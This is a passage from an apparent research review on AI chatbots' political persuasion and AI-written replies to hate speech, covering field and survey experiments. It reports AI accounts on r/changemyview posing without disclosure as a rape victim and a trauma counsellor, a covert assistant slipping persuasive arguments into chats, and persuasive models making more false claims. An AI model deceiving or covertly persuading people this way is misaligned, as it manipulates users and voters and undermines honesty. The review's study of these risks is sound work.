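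Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterms. About 0.5% of American conversations with Claude involved elections or voting, and about 0.01% included requests for advice on whom to vote for. These shares are tiny, but the total number of conversations is very large, so a slanted chatbot might still matter in a close race. It would also put off some users, as people with the covert assistant were slightly more likely to think it was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it.

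The same limits apply to a benevolent assistant that tries to slip corrections into everyday conversation. It would rarely get the chance, and a passing remark would have little effect. LeCun's filter avoids the problem because it doesn't have to wait for the user to bring up a topic.

### Persuasion in arranged conversations

Most of what researchers know about AI and political persuasion comes from conversations like the open one. The table compares the main results.

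| Experiment | Design | Audience | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, covert | Brief hidden arguments over eight weeks | US voters, 1,422 with the covert assistant | 0.034 standard deviations; 1 percentage point on a yes/no vote |
| Velez and colleagues, open | One persuasive conversation | US voters, 632 assigned to it | 0.36 standard deviations; 21 percentage points on a yes/no vote |
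| *The Levers of Political Persuasion* | One conversation; 19 models, 707 issues | UK adults, 76,977 responses | 9.4 points out of 100 on average; 15.9 with the most persuasive set-up |
| Lin and colleagues, US | Chatbot argues for Harris or Trump | 2,306 US adults | 3.9 points out of 100 towards Harris among likely Trump voters; 1.5 towards Trump among likely Harris voters |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | Chatbot argues for a leading candidate | 1,530 Canadians, 2,118 Poles | About 10 points among opposition voters |
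| Chen, Kalla and Le | Chatbot against a campaign advertisement | 12,988 US adults | Immigration: 20.3 percentage points against 13.5; minimum wage: 13.6 against 5.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI against human persuaders, by text | Online participants, on UK policies | 13.9 points out of 100 for AI; 8.3 for champion debaters; 6.9 for professional canvassers |

In the last column, some studies report how far the average answer moved on a scale, and others report how many more people ended up on the persuader's side. The second kind of number usually looks bigger. The open conversation about basic income moved 21% of the hypothetical votes, but it moved the average answer by only 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a 100-point scale. On a common scale, its effect is quite similar to the British results.

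*The Levers of Political Persuasion* tested what makes a chatbot persuasive. Tailoring its arguments to the person, which people often fear most, added less than half a point. Extra training added more. When a second model picked the most persuasive of at least a dozen draft replies at each turn, Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough for a laptop, became about as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. This means someone could run a persuasive malicious agent on a small budget. Combining everything that worked raised the effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start.

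The most persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Fact-checking rated 30% of their claims inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, a senior author of both this study and the voter study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model making more factual claims eventually runs out of accurate ones and starts "grasping at straws". An honest agent may therefore lose little by refusing to lie if there are enough true and relevant things to say, though there may not be when a rumour is new.

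People are harder to persuade about candidates than about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for one side before three national elections. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports that in the US, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were more than twice as large. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In all three countries, the chatbots for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts.

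The comparison with older advertisements is somewhat loose, since those were tested in other studies on other people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested advertisements and chatbots in the same survey. Chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges by 20.3 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. The comparison for the minimum wage is weaker, because a technical fault showed viewers a blank page instead of the advertisement and the researchers had to use an adjusted figure from earlier work. The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical chat had seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot.

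Hackenburg and colleagues found that no group of people could match AI at persuasion in text. They gave cash prizes and hours of paid preparation to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international tournaments. After 43 of these debaters studied the AI that had beaten them, their persuasive effect rose only to 9.7 points. In another trial, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

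Five to ten months later, the AI's advantage had shrunk. Its effect on political attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A government that used trained volunteers to answer malicious chatbots would lose most individual exchanges, at least in text. But if each side talked to people only once, little of either side's effect would remain by the following year.

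### How few people accept an invitation

These numbers come from people who had agreed to talk. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to find such people by advertising on Meta's platforms. The ads invited users to chat with a political chatbot, first without pay and then for a $1 payment. Of the 8,253 users shown the paid offer, 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages.

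In the same researchers' survey experiment, a conversation raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points. If it worked equally well on those 73 people, the average shift across everyone who saw the offer would be about a ninth of a point. An election office that advertised a chatbot to correct a rumour should expect a similarly small average shift, unless its offer was much more attractive.

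The researchers still estimated that chatbots were cheaper than video advertisements, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter against $100. But they assumed that a chatbot would keep all of its survey effect in real life while an advertisement would keep only 1%, the lowest of twelve experts' estimates. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter. Chatbots may persuade better than advertisements and still be a worse way to spend the money, because an advertiser can show a video to people who never asked for it.

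### The undisclosed bots on r/changemyview

A bot in a public forum can reach people without first inviting them to chat. On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion, ask others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts there without telling members or moderators. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments.

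The moderators made the experiment public on April 26, 2025, and listed bot accounts that had posed as a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had randomly assigned posts to three kinds of bot. The generic bot received only the post it was answering. The personalised bot also received another model's guesses about the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on the author's posting history. The third was trained on comments that had won deltas.

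In a draft called *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers reported success rates of 17% for the generic bot, 18% for the personalised one and 9% for the one trained on old comments. The rate for ordinary users was about 3%. They also wrote that no user had voiced suspicion that AI was behind the accounts. The one-point difference between the generic and personalised bots is consistent with the small effect of personalisation in the British experiments, so the intrusive profiling seems to have made the bots very little more persuasive.

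The sixfold lead over humans is a poor guide to how AI compares with a person who is really trying. The 3% came from whatever ordinary members wrote, including short and careless replies, and the researchers didn't assign posts at random to humans and bots. The trials against debaters and canvassers are a better guide, and in those AI's effect was less than double the debaters'. A delta also records only that someone said they had changed their mind, on a forum where people go for that purpose, and nobody checked what they thought a month later.

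How much the lies contributed also can't be determined, because none of the three kinds of bot disclosed that it was an AI, so there are no undisguised accounts for comparison. Claiming to have survived abuse gives a reply an authority that no chatbot can honestly have. But the bots also wrote quickly, fluently and at length, and those qualities made AI persuasive in the arranged conversations without a made-up past.

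Members and moderators were furious. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-generated comments, and the researchers had contacted the moderators only after collecting the data. The moderators complained to the university and asked it to prevent publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. The university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

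The researchers said they had read every comment before it went up, and argued that a realistic test needed people who didn't know about it. The second point has some merit, since an announced experiment would have measured something else. The moderators replied that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on anyone. That method is less realistic, but it doesn't leave members wondering which of the personal stories they had answered were real.

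University researchers ran these bots for a study and checked what they posted for harmful content. The bots were mild for an influence operation, and they still caused this reaction. Anyone who fights malicious bots with disguised friendly ones should expect the same reaction if caught, and would have to keep the secret for years instead of four months.

### What an honest agent gives up

A benevolent agent can probably say openly that it is an AI without becoming much less persuasive. In a 2025 study by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, some participants talked to a chatbot that introduced itself as an AI, and others to the same model posing as a human. Both argued for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. The difference in effect was 0.00 points on a five-point scale straight afterwards, and 0.02 after five weeks. The margin of error allows for a loss of up to about a sixth of the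 chatbot's total effect, so disclosure may still reduce persuasion slightly.

Other experiments had similar results. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) stated their finding on written policy messages in their paper's title, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Admitting that an AI is trying to persuade people doesn't seem to stop it from working either. The voters in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the basic income experiment, people who had the open conversation rated the chatbot as far more biased and far more intent on persuading them than people who chatted about autumn did, but it still shifted their views ten times as much as the covert assistant did.

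People nevertheless dislike political campaigns using AI to contact them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people each in the US and UK to name a political issue they cared about. Each person then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted either to inform or to persuade them, through either a human or an AI chatbot. On seven-point scales, using AI made the contact less acceptable by 0.58 points in the US and 0.55 in the UK. It also lowered people's opinion of the organisation by about half a point and made them more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. It didn't change their willingness to take part in the conversation itself.

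These findings probably don't conflict, because they measure different things. A labelled chatbot can change someone's mind about a policy while making them think worse of whoever sent it. The outreach experiment also asked people to judge a description of a contact from an opponent, so the penalty to the sender's reputation could well be smaller for a neutral election office, or among people who have had a useful conversation. Still, if the penalty is real, it falls mostly on honest senders, because an election office has to keep its name and will need people's trust at the next election, while a malicious operator works anonymously and can abandon an account once someone exposes it.

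Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that people felt much less pressured when the contact was meant to inform rather than persuade them. Describing it as an attempt to persuade raised the perceived threat to their freedom by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK, while using AI raised it by only 0.19 and 0.27. In the debunking experiments, a chatbot told to inform people did as well as one told to persuade them. A benevolent agent could therefore say that it is an AI and present the facts without trying to persuade, with no obvious loss of effect.

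A reputation for bias may be more of a problem than the label. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026), ChatGPT tried to talk people out of misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. An attacker can therefore accuse the election office's chatbot of working for one party, which takes less effort than refuting what it says.

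An honest agent's biggest disadvantage is probably that it can't pose as many independent people. Readers will rightly treat ten labelled bots from one election office as one voice, while ten hidden accounts can pass for ten neighbours who all heard about the flooded school. None of the label experiments tested this, since each participant met a single message or a single chatbot, so they don't show that honesty is only a small disadvantage against a swarm.

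### Who needs an invitation

One can read these findings as reassuring, because chatbots persuade people in long conversations, people seldom have long conversations about politics with chatbots, and a chatbot that forces the subject gives itself away. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose own results are among the most alarming, point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive each exposure is. For mass persuasion, then, whose content gets seen may matter more than how persuasive it is. On this view, the large effects in the table are a poor guide both to the danger of malicious chatbots and to how much good a benevolent one could do.

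The Zurich experiment is the best argument against taking comfort from the finding that contact is scarce. Its bots joined arguments that were already under way, so they didn't have to steer anyone towards a subject. A malicious operator can do this on any platform that fails to catch it. An honest operator can too, but it has to follow each forum's rules and identify itself, and fewer forums will want it. Scarce contact therefore limits both kinds of operator inside a private assistant, but mostly the honest kind in a public feed.

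It is less certain how much a bot gains from being there. The people it answered on r/changemyview had promised to consider replies, which most social media users never do. A two-sentence comment that someone scrolls past is closer to the covert assistant's 54 words than to a real conversation, and those words had very little effect even when they were delivered. A swarm of bots could make up for that by repeating the message or looking like a majority. The Zurich researchers counted the deltas they won from original posters, but didn't measure the effect on the much larger number of people who read the exchange without commenting.

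Hackenburg and colleagues note that users already summon chatbots into political debates online. This gives an honest, labelled bot contact it otherwise lacks, with permission and in front of an audience. But people have to doubt a claim before they ask a chatbot about it, so a voter who is sure that the Oak Street school has flooded has no reason to ask.

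## AI replies to hateful posts on Twitter/X

Unlike the people the bots answered on r/changemyview, someone who posts abuse about Muslims or immigrants hasn't asked for an argument, and the post often makes no factual claim that a reply could correct. A reply might still shame the user into deleting the post, or make readers less willing to like it. Since 2015, several teams have tested this on Twitter by replying to a randomly chosen group of hateful users and leaving others alone. People wrote the replies in the early experiments, and the results were good enough to make automation look worthwhile.

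### What human-written replies achieved

In the summer of 2015, Kevin Munger searched Twitter for white men who had used a racist slur against another user and who regularly posted offensive language. He replied to them from fake accounts, always with the same reminder that such language hurts real people (Munger, 2016, *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted*). Each account's cartoon avatar showed either a white man or a black man, and each account had either no more than 10 followers or at least 500, most of which Munger had bought. The experiment covered 242 men, including a control group that got no reply.

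Only the white account with many followers clearly reduced use of the slur. In the first week, the 50 men who heard from it used the slur 0.26 fewer times a day than the control group. Over a month the reduction was 0.11 a day, and after two months Munger could no longer detect one. Among men who showed their real name or face, those who heard from the black account with few followers used the slur more than the control group did, though only 84 men across all five groups showed their name or face.

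The wording of the replies never changed, so their effect depended on who appeared to be sending them. This is a problem for anyone who wants a benevolent agent to do the same job, because a bot that is labelled as one can't pass for a white man with a following, and buying followers would be dishonest.

Later experiments varied the message instead. *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech* (Hangartner, Gennaro et al., 2021) randomly assigned 1,350 users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to receive an appeal to empathy, a warning about consequences, a humorous reply or no reply. Appeals to empathy increased deletions of the original post by 0.2 standard deviations and reduced new hateful posts over the next four weeks by 0.1 standard deviations. Warnings and humour had no consistent effect.

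Several of the same researchers then tested which appeal to empathy works best. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,102 users who posted xenophobic messages between November 2021 and January 2022, before Elon Musk bought the company. One reply asked the user to imagine reading the post as a member of the targeted group, such as an Asian American. Another asked them to remember the last time someone attacked them on Twitter. A third mentioned a friend from the targeted group who found such posts hurtful. The fourth simply told the user not to use language like that.

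In the control group, 5.1% of users deleted their post, compared with 8.7% of those who got any of the three empathetic replies. This difference remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. Among users who got simple disapproval, 6.6% deleted their post, but the difference from the control group could be chance. The share of xenophobic messages among users' later posts fell from 0.6% to 0.3%, which could also be chance. Of the 418 answers users sent back, 13 were apologies, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the abuse or attacked the account that had replied.

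The replies may also have affected onlookers. Hateful posts in the control group averaged 1.98 likes over four weeks, compared with 0.91 for posts that got an empathetic reply. Deleted posts counted as having no likes, but the extra deletions were far too few to explain a drop of more than half, unless the deleted posts were unusually popular. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on deletions, because the difference in likes was no longer statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests.

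So one extra post was deleted for about every 28 good human replies, up to a day after the post went up. The effect is real, but it removes only a few percent of the posts and does nothing for people who had already read them.

### Tailored AI replies against fixed messages

Writing replies by hand is slow and exposes people to a lot of abuse. A fixed message is quick but is not tailored to the post. A language model seems to solve both problems, since it can write a separate reply to each post.

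*Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel, 2024) tested replies to hateful posts on X in June and July 2024. The researchers found posts with a keyword search, checked by hand that each was hateful, and randomly assigned the users who had posted them to five groups. One group got a fixed, human-written reply appealing to empathy, and another got one warning about consequences. Two more groups got replies with the same aims, but written for each user's particular post by Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. The fifth group got no reply. Nobody got more than one reply, and 2,664 users remained in the analysis.

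One of the fixed warnings was that "the internet has a long memory". The AI's warnings were more specific. For example, when someone used a slur for Jews about the rapper Drake, the AI explained that the word was antisemitic and could damage the poster's reputation. The researchers checked the AI's replies before posting them and used accounts designed to look like ordinary people's.

Two weeks later, the researchers checked whether the author had deleted the post. They also used software to count hateful messages among up to 100 of the author's latest posts, and to measure how the posts' toxicity had changed from the two weeks before the reply.

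| Reply | Authors who deleted the post | Hateful posts in the next two weeks | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| AI, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| AI, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are simple averages. Bär and colleagues also adjusted for differences between users, such as how hateful their earlier posts had been, to make the comparison more precise. After this adjustment, the fixed warning reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per user, or about 11%. No other reply, including the tailored AI replies, produced a statistically significant improvement on any of the three outcomes.

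### Did the AI replies backfire?

The word "backfire" in the paper's title covers two comparisons, one of which is with not replying at all. The empathetic AI replies backfired in this strict sense, since people who got one were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who got no reply, on the adjusted figures. But a fixed empathy message written by people reduced deletions by almost as much (2.6 points), so the problem seems to be the appeal to empathy rather than the AI. The AI replies were also followed by slightly fewer hateful posts than no reply, although that difference could be due to chance.

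Users who got an AI warning later wrote 0.84 more hateful posts than users who got the fixed warning. Toxicity rose 2.8 points more among users who got AI empathy than among those who got fixed empathy. These results are a good reason to prefer the fixed messages, but they don't show that AI replies were worse than no reply. Compared with no reply, the adjusted estimate for AI warnings leans slightly towards fewer hateful posts.

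Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. Bär and colleagues compared four replies with silence on three outcomes, then compared AI-written replies with fixed messages on the same outcomes for each of the two strategies. That makes 18 tests, and about one would pass by luck even if there were no real effects.

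Four of the 18 passed:

- fewer hateful posts after the fixed warning than after no reply (p = 0.022);
- more hateful posts after the AI warning than after the fixed one (0.032);
- fewer deletions after AI empathy than after no reply (0.035);
- a larger rise in toxicity after AI empathy than after fixed empathy (0.048).

Four significant results are more than chance would usually produce, but two of them depend on the group that got the fixed warning having done well. None of the four would remain significant after the kind of correction that Gennaro and colleagues applied. The 0.84 figure also stopped being significant (p = 0.107) when the researchers let the effect differ for users who pay for X Premium.

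The same doubts apply to the finding that fixed warnings work. In the 2021 experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, empathy worked and warnings didn't. In 2024, Bär and colleagues found the opposite, even though they had modelled their fixed messages on the earlier ones. Fixed warnings can't be treated as a proven remedy until that reversal is explained.

The empathetic AI replies almost certainly didn't repeat the earlier success of human-written replies, though the evidence that they backfired is weaker. Gennaro and colleagues found that human-written replies increased deletions by 3.6 points. That is well outside the margin of error for the AI replies, which runs from roughly 0.2 to 5.6 points *fewer* deletions.

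### Possible reasons for the failure

Bär and colleagues suspect that the platform had changed. Twitter still enforced its rules on hate fairly actively in 2021, while critics described X in 2024 as more hostile and less likely to punish anyone. A user who expects no consequences has less reason to delete a post. The results for Premium subscribers, whose posts X promotes and is less likely to remove, offer some support for this. Their toxicity rose more than other users' after both kinds of empathetic reply. But this finding comes from a side analysis with several more tests, so it could easily be a fluke.

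Another possible explanation is that people noticed the replies came from a machine and resented it, but the experiment didn't measure whether they noticed. In the arranged conversations described earlier, a chatbot was only slightly less persuasive when it said it was an AI, although those people had agreed to talk and weren't being reprimanded.

The design also makes it impossible to tell whether the tailoring or the AI caused the trouble, because the model wrote all the tailored replies and people wrote all the fixed ones. Perhaps any tailored reply gives an angry author something specific to dispute, whereas a general remark about job prospects doesn't. One author in the sample had written that Joe Biden was a Nazi, and the AI replied that it was harmful to call someone a Nazi "without evidence", which could easily prompt the author to offer some.

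Llama 3 is also an old model by now. Bär and colleagues tried GPT-4 and saw no real difference in the replies, but the models of 2026 are much more capable than either. I expect the extra capability to help less here than in a long conversation, because the replies had to fit into 30 to 40 words. AI lost its lead over champion debaters when its messages had to be almost that short.

### A Polish bot and the people reading

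A year before the German trial, a Polish team tried AI replies on the same platform and reported success. In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) used a bot to reply to hateful posts about Ukrainian refugees in August and September 2023. GPT-4 wrote replies of up to 200 characters, drawing on 23 articles the team had vetted. A person approved each reply before it was posted, and the account disclosed that it was a bot. The team replied to 753 posts and left 729 others alone as a control group.

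The researchers measured how many likes each hateful post gained per new view over the following days, but did not track the people who wrote the posts. On original posts that gained at least 10 more views, likes fell from about 3.5 per 100 views to 2.7, a drop of 23%. On original posts that gained at least 100 views, the drop was only 8% and could be due to chance. Hateful posts that were themselves replies to someone else showed no reliable change.

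The researchers think a single reply gets lost among the many others under a popular post. If so, the bot works best under less popular posts, but most of the people exposed to hate see it in posts that spread widely. The bot could reply several times under a popular post, but then it would start to look like spam.

This result is about as fragile as the German ones. The 23% drop had a p-value of 0.027, but the test appears to have looked only for a decrease. A test for a change in either direction would give about 0.054. The two groups may also have differed from the start. Human checkers rejected 406 of 1,282 draft replies, 168 of them for reasons other than a wrongly flagged post, such as a poor or off-topic reply. Posts that GPT-4 answered poorly would therefore have dropped out of the group with replies, but similar posts may have stayed in the control group.

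The bot clearly prompted more discussion, with replies from other users rising from 0.32 to 0.81 per 100 views on original posts with at least 10 new views. Nobody classified those replies, so they could have come from people opposing the hate or from the hateful poster and friends attacking the bot. The extra replies don't seem to have made X show the hateful posts to more people, since the median post gained 78 views when the bot had replied and about 88 when it hadn't.

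The Polish and German results can both be right, because they concern different people. Bär and colleagues measured what the author did next, and Podolak and colleagues measured what readers did with the post. A reply might irritate the author and still make a stranger hesitate before pressing "like". The replies differed too. The Polish bot often corrected a factual claim about refugees and linked to a source, while the German accounts told people how to behave. (The links themselves made no difference to likes, though posts where the bot had used one drew more replies.)

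The Polish measure is more useful against malicious agents, since a reply can't shame a bot. However, neither trial measured readers' opinions. Because a like is public, someone can agree with a post but choose not to like it.

### What onlookers make of a bot

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 young people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent about it. The researchers built a copy of a Chinese question-and-answer site and showed participants hateful posts about gender, race, region and occupation. Under each post, a bot named Civilbot, labelled as belonging to the platform, gave a reply written by GPT-5. The researchers interviewed the participants afterwards.

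The participants mostly found the bot credible, and took its replies as a sign that the community didn't accept hate. But they thought its reasoning was shallow and "too AI-like", which made it less persuasive. Replies that gave reasons or facts tended to do better than replies that condemned the author or expressed sympathy with the target, particularly when the tone was friendly. That fits the finding from the conspiracy experiments that facts accounted for most of the effect.

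The bot had a small and mixed effect on whether people would speak up themselves. Some saw a good reply as an example to follow, while others felt that the bot had dealt with the problem and they didn't need to reply. A bad reply discouraged some people from joining in and prompted others to write a better one. If many people feel they can leave the problem to the bot, a platform full of counter-bots could end up with fewer human objections to hate, and readers would lose the best evidence that other people disapprove of it.

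It's hard to say how common this effect is. The study had no group that saw hateful posts without a bot, and it recorded people's intentions within minutes, on a site without the usual likes. All the participants already disliked hate speech, so the study can't show whether a bot would sway a reader who was partly inclined to agree with the post.

### Better tailoring, judged by other people

The German trial may have used the wrong sort of tailoring, since its AI saw only the hateful post. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) gave a model much more context. They tested 36 set-ups for answering toxic comments in political forums on Reddit. Some showed the model the previous two messages in the conversation, some added ten of the commenter's earlier posts or a summary of the commenter's style and interests,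 and some involved extra training on examples of counterspeech.

A few simple set-ups that combined the conversation with the author's history produced replies that human judges rated as more suitable and more persuasive than the untailored ones. Many of the other tailored set-ups did no better, and several did worse, so adding more information about a person doesn't reliably help. Cima and colleagues used LLaMA2-13B, a small model from 2023, and a current model would probably make better use of the extra information.

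But the survey's judges were paid strangers reading someone else's argument, so the replies they preferred still have to be tested on people who write toxic comments. Those people may react quite differently to a bot that has read their old posts. Some would find it creepy, and the intrusive profiling on r/changemyview gained the Zurich researchers very little.

There doesn't seem to be a newer completed field experiment on AI replies to hate speech that would update the 2024 result. The closest is *Suppressing the Spread of Pro-Russian Narratives on the War in Ukraine* (Kobayashi, Ben Gal and colleagues), which tests AI replies to political propaganda. Several AI agents with different roles repeatedly revise the instructions for a reply to make it more persuasive, more emotionally engaging and more likely to be shared. The system then answers randomly chosen pro-Russian posts on X as soon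 as possible after they appear, and the researchers track likes, reposts and views. The trial was still running when they wrote their abstract, and they don't appear to have published results. It should show whether faster and more polished replies slow a post's spread, but like the Polish trial, it won't measure how the replies affect the people who wrote the posts.

### Helping people write their own replies

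AI could also help people answer hateful posts themselves. The replies would then come from real people with real identities, which avoids the problem Munger's results raise for labelled bots. They may also be more persuasive, since *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) mentions studies that found machine-written counterspeech less persuasive than human-written counterspeech. *The role of AI in counterspeech*, an expert study from the German research institute bidt, recommends using AI to help people spot hate speech, decide whether to respond, word the response and cope with what follows. It predicts that beginners would benefit most.

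*Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (Li, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tested AI help with wording among 550 people, who replied to posts that were sceptical about vaccines rather than hateful. Some participants wrote alone, some used a chatbot, some used a tool that offered set kinds of help, and some had AI rewrite their draft.

People who wrote with AI rated their own replies as more effective (5.98 to 6.16 on a seven-point scale) than people who wrote alone did (5.69). The replies written with AI contained more information and analysis, but they sounded less like the people who wrote them, and ratings for authentic tone fell from 6.28 to about 5.8. These are the writers' opinions of their own work, and a vaccine sceptic might see it differently.

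More disappointingly, AI help didn't make people more willing to post the replies they had written, even though those who thought their reply was effective were more willing to post it. People who had answered hateful posts before were also more willing, with or without AI. This suggests that willingness depends a lot on the person, and that a writing tool may mostly improve the replies of people who would have spoken up anyway. Getting more people to reply probably takes organisation, which volunteer groups in Germany have tried.

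## Counter-campaigns by volume: organised repliers in Germany and celebrity videos in Nigeria

A single reply rarely gets a hateful post deleted, and it is easily lost under a popular post. One remedy is to send far more messages, which is the thing AI could do most cheaply. People have already tried this without AI. In Germany, thousands of volunteers worked together to answer hateful tweets. In Nigeria, researchers paid X to show a video repeatedly to users who had engaged with ethnic hate.

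### A troll army and its opponents

Reconquista Germanica was a far-right group formed two months before Germany's federal election of September 2017 to help the radical-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). Applicants had to prove their political views in online interviews. Leaders issued daily orders about whom to attack, and each member usually ran several accounts, so the group did by hand some of what an AI swarm would automate. At its peak it may have had about 5,000 active members.

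In late April 2018, shortly after journalists exposed the group, the television satirist Jan Böhmermann encouraged people to form an opposing one, Reconquista Internet. About 62,000 people had registered by around May 10, but only 4,000 to 5,000 stayed active over the first few months, and by the end of July the group had splintered. Members shared links to tweets that needed a response, and others joined in. Under their code, they were expected to argue with respect and reason, but nobody told them what to write.

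*Impact and dynamics of hate and counter speech online* (Garland, Young and colleagues, 2021) examines how political conversations on German Twitter changed over these years. The researchers identified each side's tweets with software that many of them had built for *Countering hate on social media* (Garland, Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues, 2020). They trained it on about 9 million tweets, a little over half from known accounts of the hate group and the rest from accounts linked to the counter-group. The software converted the wording of each tweet into 300 numbers, then estimated the probability that the tweet came from the hate group. The researchers averaged the estimates of 25 versions of the software and labelled a tweet hateful if the average was at least 70%, counterspeech if it was at most 30%, and neutral otherwise.

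The software classified 57% of test tweets from the two groups, and about 88% of those classifications were correct. The researchers also asked 28 German speakers to rate 5,000 tweets. Their ratings agreed closely with the software's scores, though less closely for counterspeech than for hate.

But the software had only learned to tell which group's tweets a new tweet resembled. It would probably count an angry tweet blaming Angela Merkel for crimes by refugees as hate. It would count a tweet calling AfD voters Nazis as counterspeech, even if that tweet didn't reply to anyone.

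### What changed when the volunteers organised

Garland and colleagues applied the software to 181,370 conversations from January 2015 to December 2018, containing 1.2 million tweets, that had all started under posts by 23 news outlets, journalists and politicians. Before Reconquista Internet formed, about 30% of the tweets were hateful and 13% were counterspeech. By around September 2018, hate had fallen to about 25% and counterspeech had risen to 21% or 22%. Counterspeech also began to attract more likes and longer discussions.

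Some of this change is arithmetic, because the figures are shares of the conversation. Suppose 100 tweets from the earlier period include 30 hateful ones and 13 counterspeech ones. If volunteers add 11 more counterspeech tweets, counterspeech rises to about 22% and hate falls to 27%, although the number of hateful tweets has not changed. This effect could account for more than half of the five-point drop. Diluting hate has some value, since readers see more people objecting to it, but getting people to stop posting it would achieve more. Dilution is also the part of the effect that bots could most easily reproduce.

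The day-to-day pattern is harder to explain by dilution. In the 16 months when only the hate group was organised, days with more counterspeech tended to be followed by days with more hate and less counterspeech. After the volunteers organised, they tended to be followed by days with less hate and more counterspeech. Garland and colleagues had expected organisation to help, because research on bullying finds that bystanders are more willing to step in when their peers support them. If peer support is the reason, labelled bots could post as much as the volunteers did and still give nervous bystanders much less support.

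The improvement was interrupted for several months in the summer of 2018, when conversations became more hateful after almost every kind of tweet, including counterspeech. Large far-right rallies took place in Chemnitz and elsewhere around that time. Counterspeech seemed to work better again in the autumn, when there was a big counter-rally in Berlin.

Events like these are the main reason Garland and colleagues make no causal claim. To measure what the volunteers achieved, they needed a control group of similar conversations that the volunteers couldn't affect, but they didn't have one. They had chosen the 23 accounts because the organised groups were active there. Terrorist attacks, elections and rallies also shifted the conversation, and the usual statistical substitutes for a control group didn't suit the data.

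The journalists' exposé could explain some of the drop, because it may have driven some people out of the hate group just as the counter-group was forming. Moderation could also explain some of it. Users commonly report accounts on the other side for breaking the rules, and the researchers couldn't tell which accounts Twitter had suspended.

A later analysis suggests the improvement was smaller. For *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), Lasser, Herderich and colleagues trained different software on human judgements of whether a tweet was hateful, regardless of its politics, and used it to study more than 130,000 of these German conversations. Hate dipped briefly after Reconquista Internet formed and then rose again, but at the end of 2018 it was still below its earlier level.

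Lasser and colleagues also found that, of the kinds of tweet they compared, plain opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when no facts supported them. Constructive comments, such as giving facts or pointing out contradictions, had no reliable effect on hate in the next tweet and made it more toxic. This seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where facts mattered most, but people there had agreed to a discussion and weren't arguing in public about refugees. The German evidence is also weaker because the replies were not randomly assigned.

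Angry tweets generally led to more hate, and people who answer hate often get angry. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* found that counterspeech in hateful Reddit communities was about 88% more toxic than replies that were neither hateful nor counterspeech. AI has an advantage here because a model can write thousands of replies without becoming less polite.

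### A video for people who had engaged with hate

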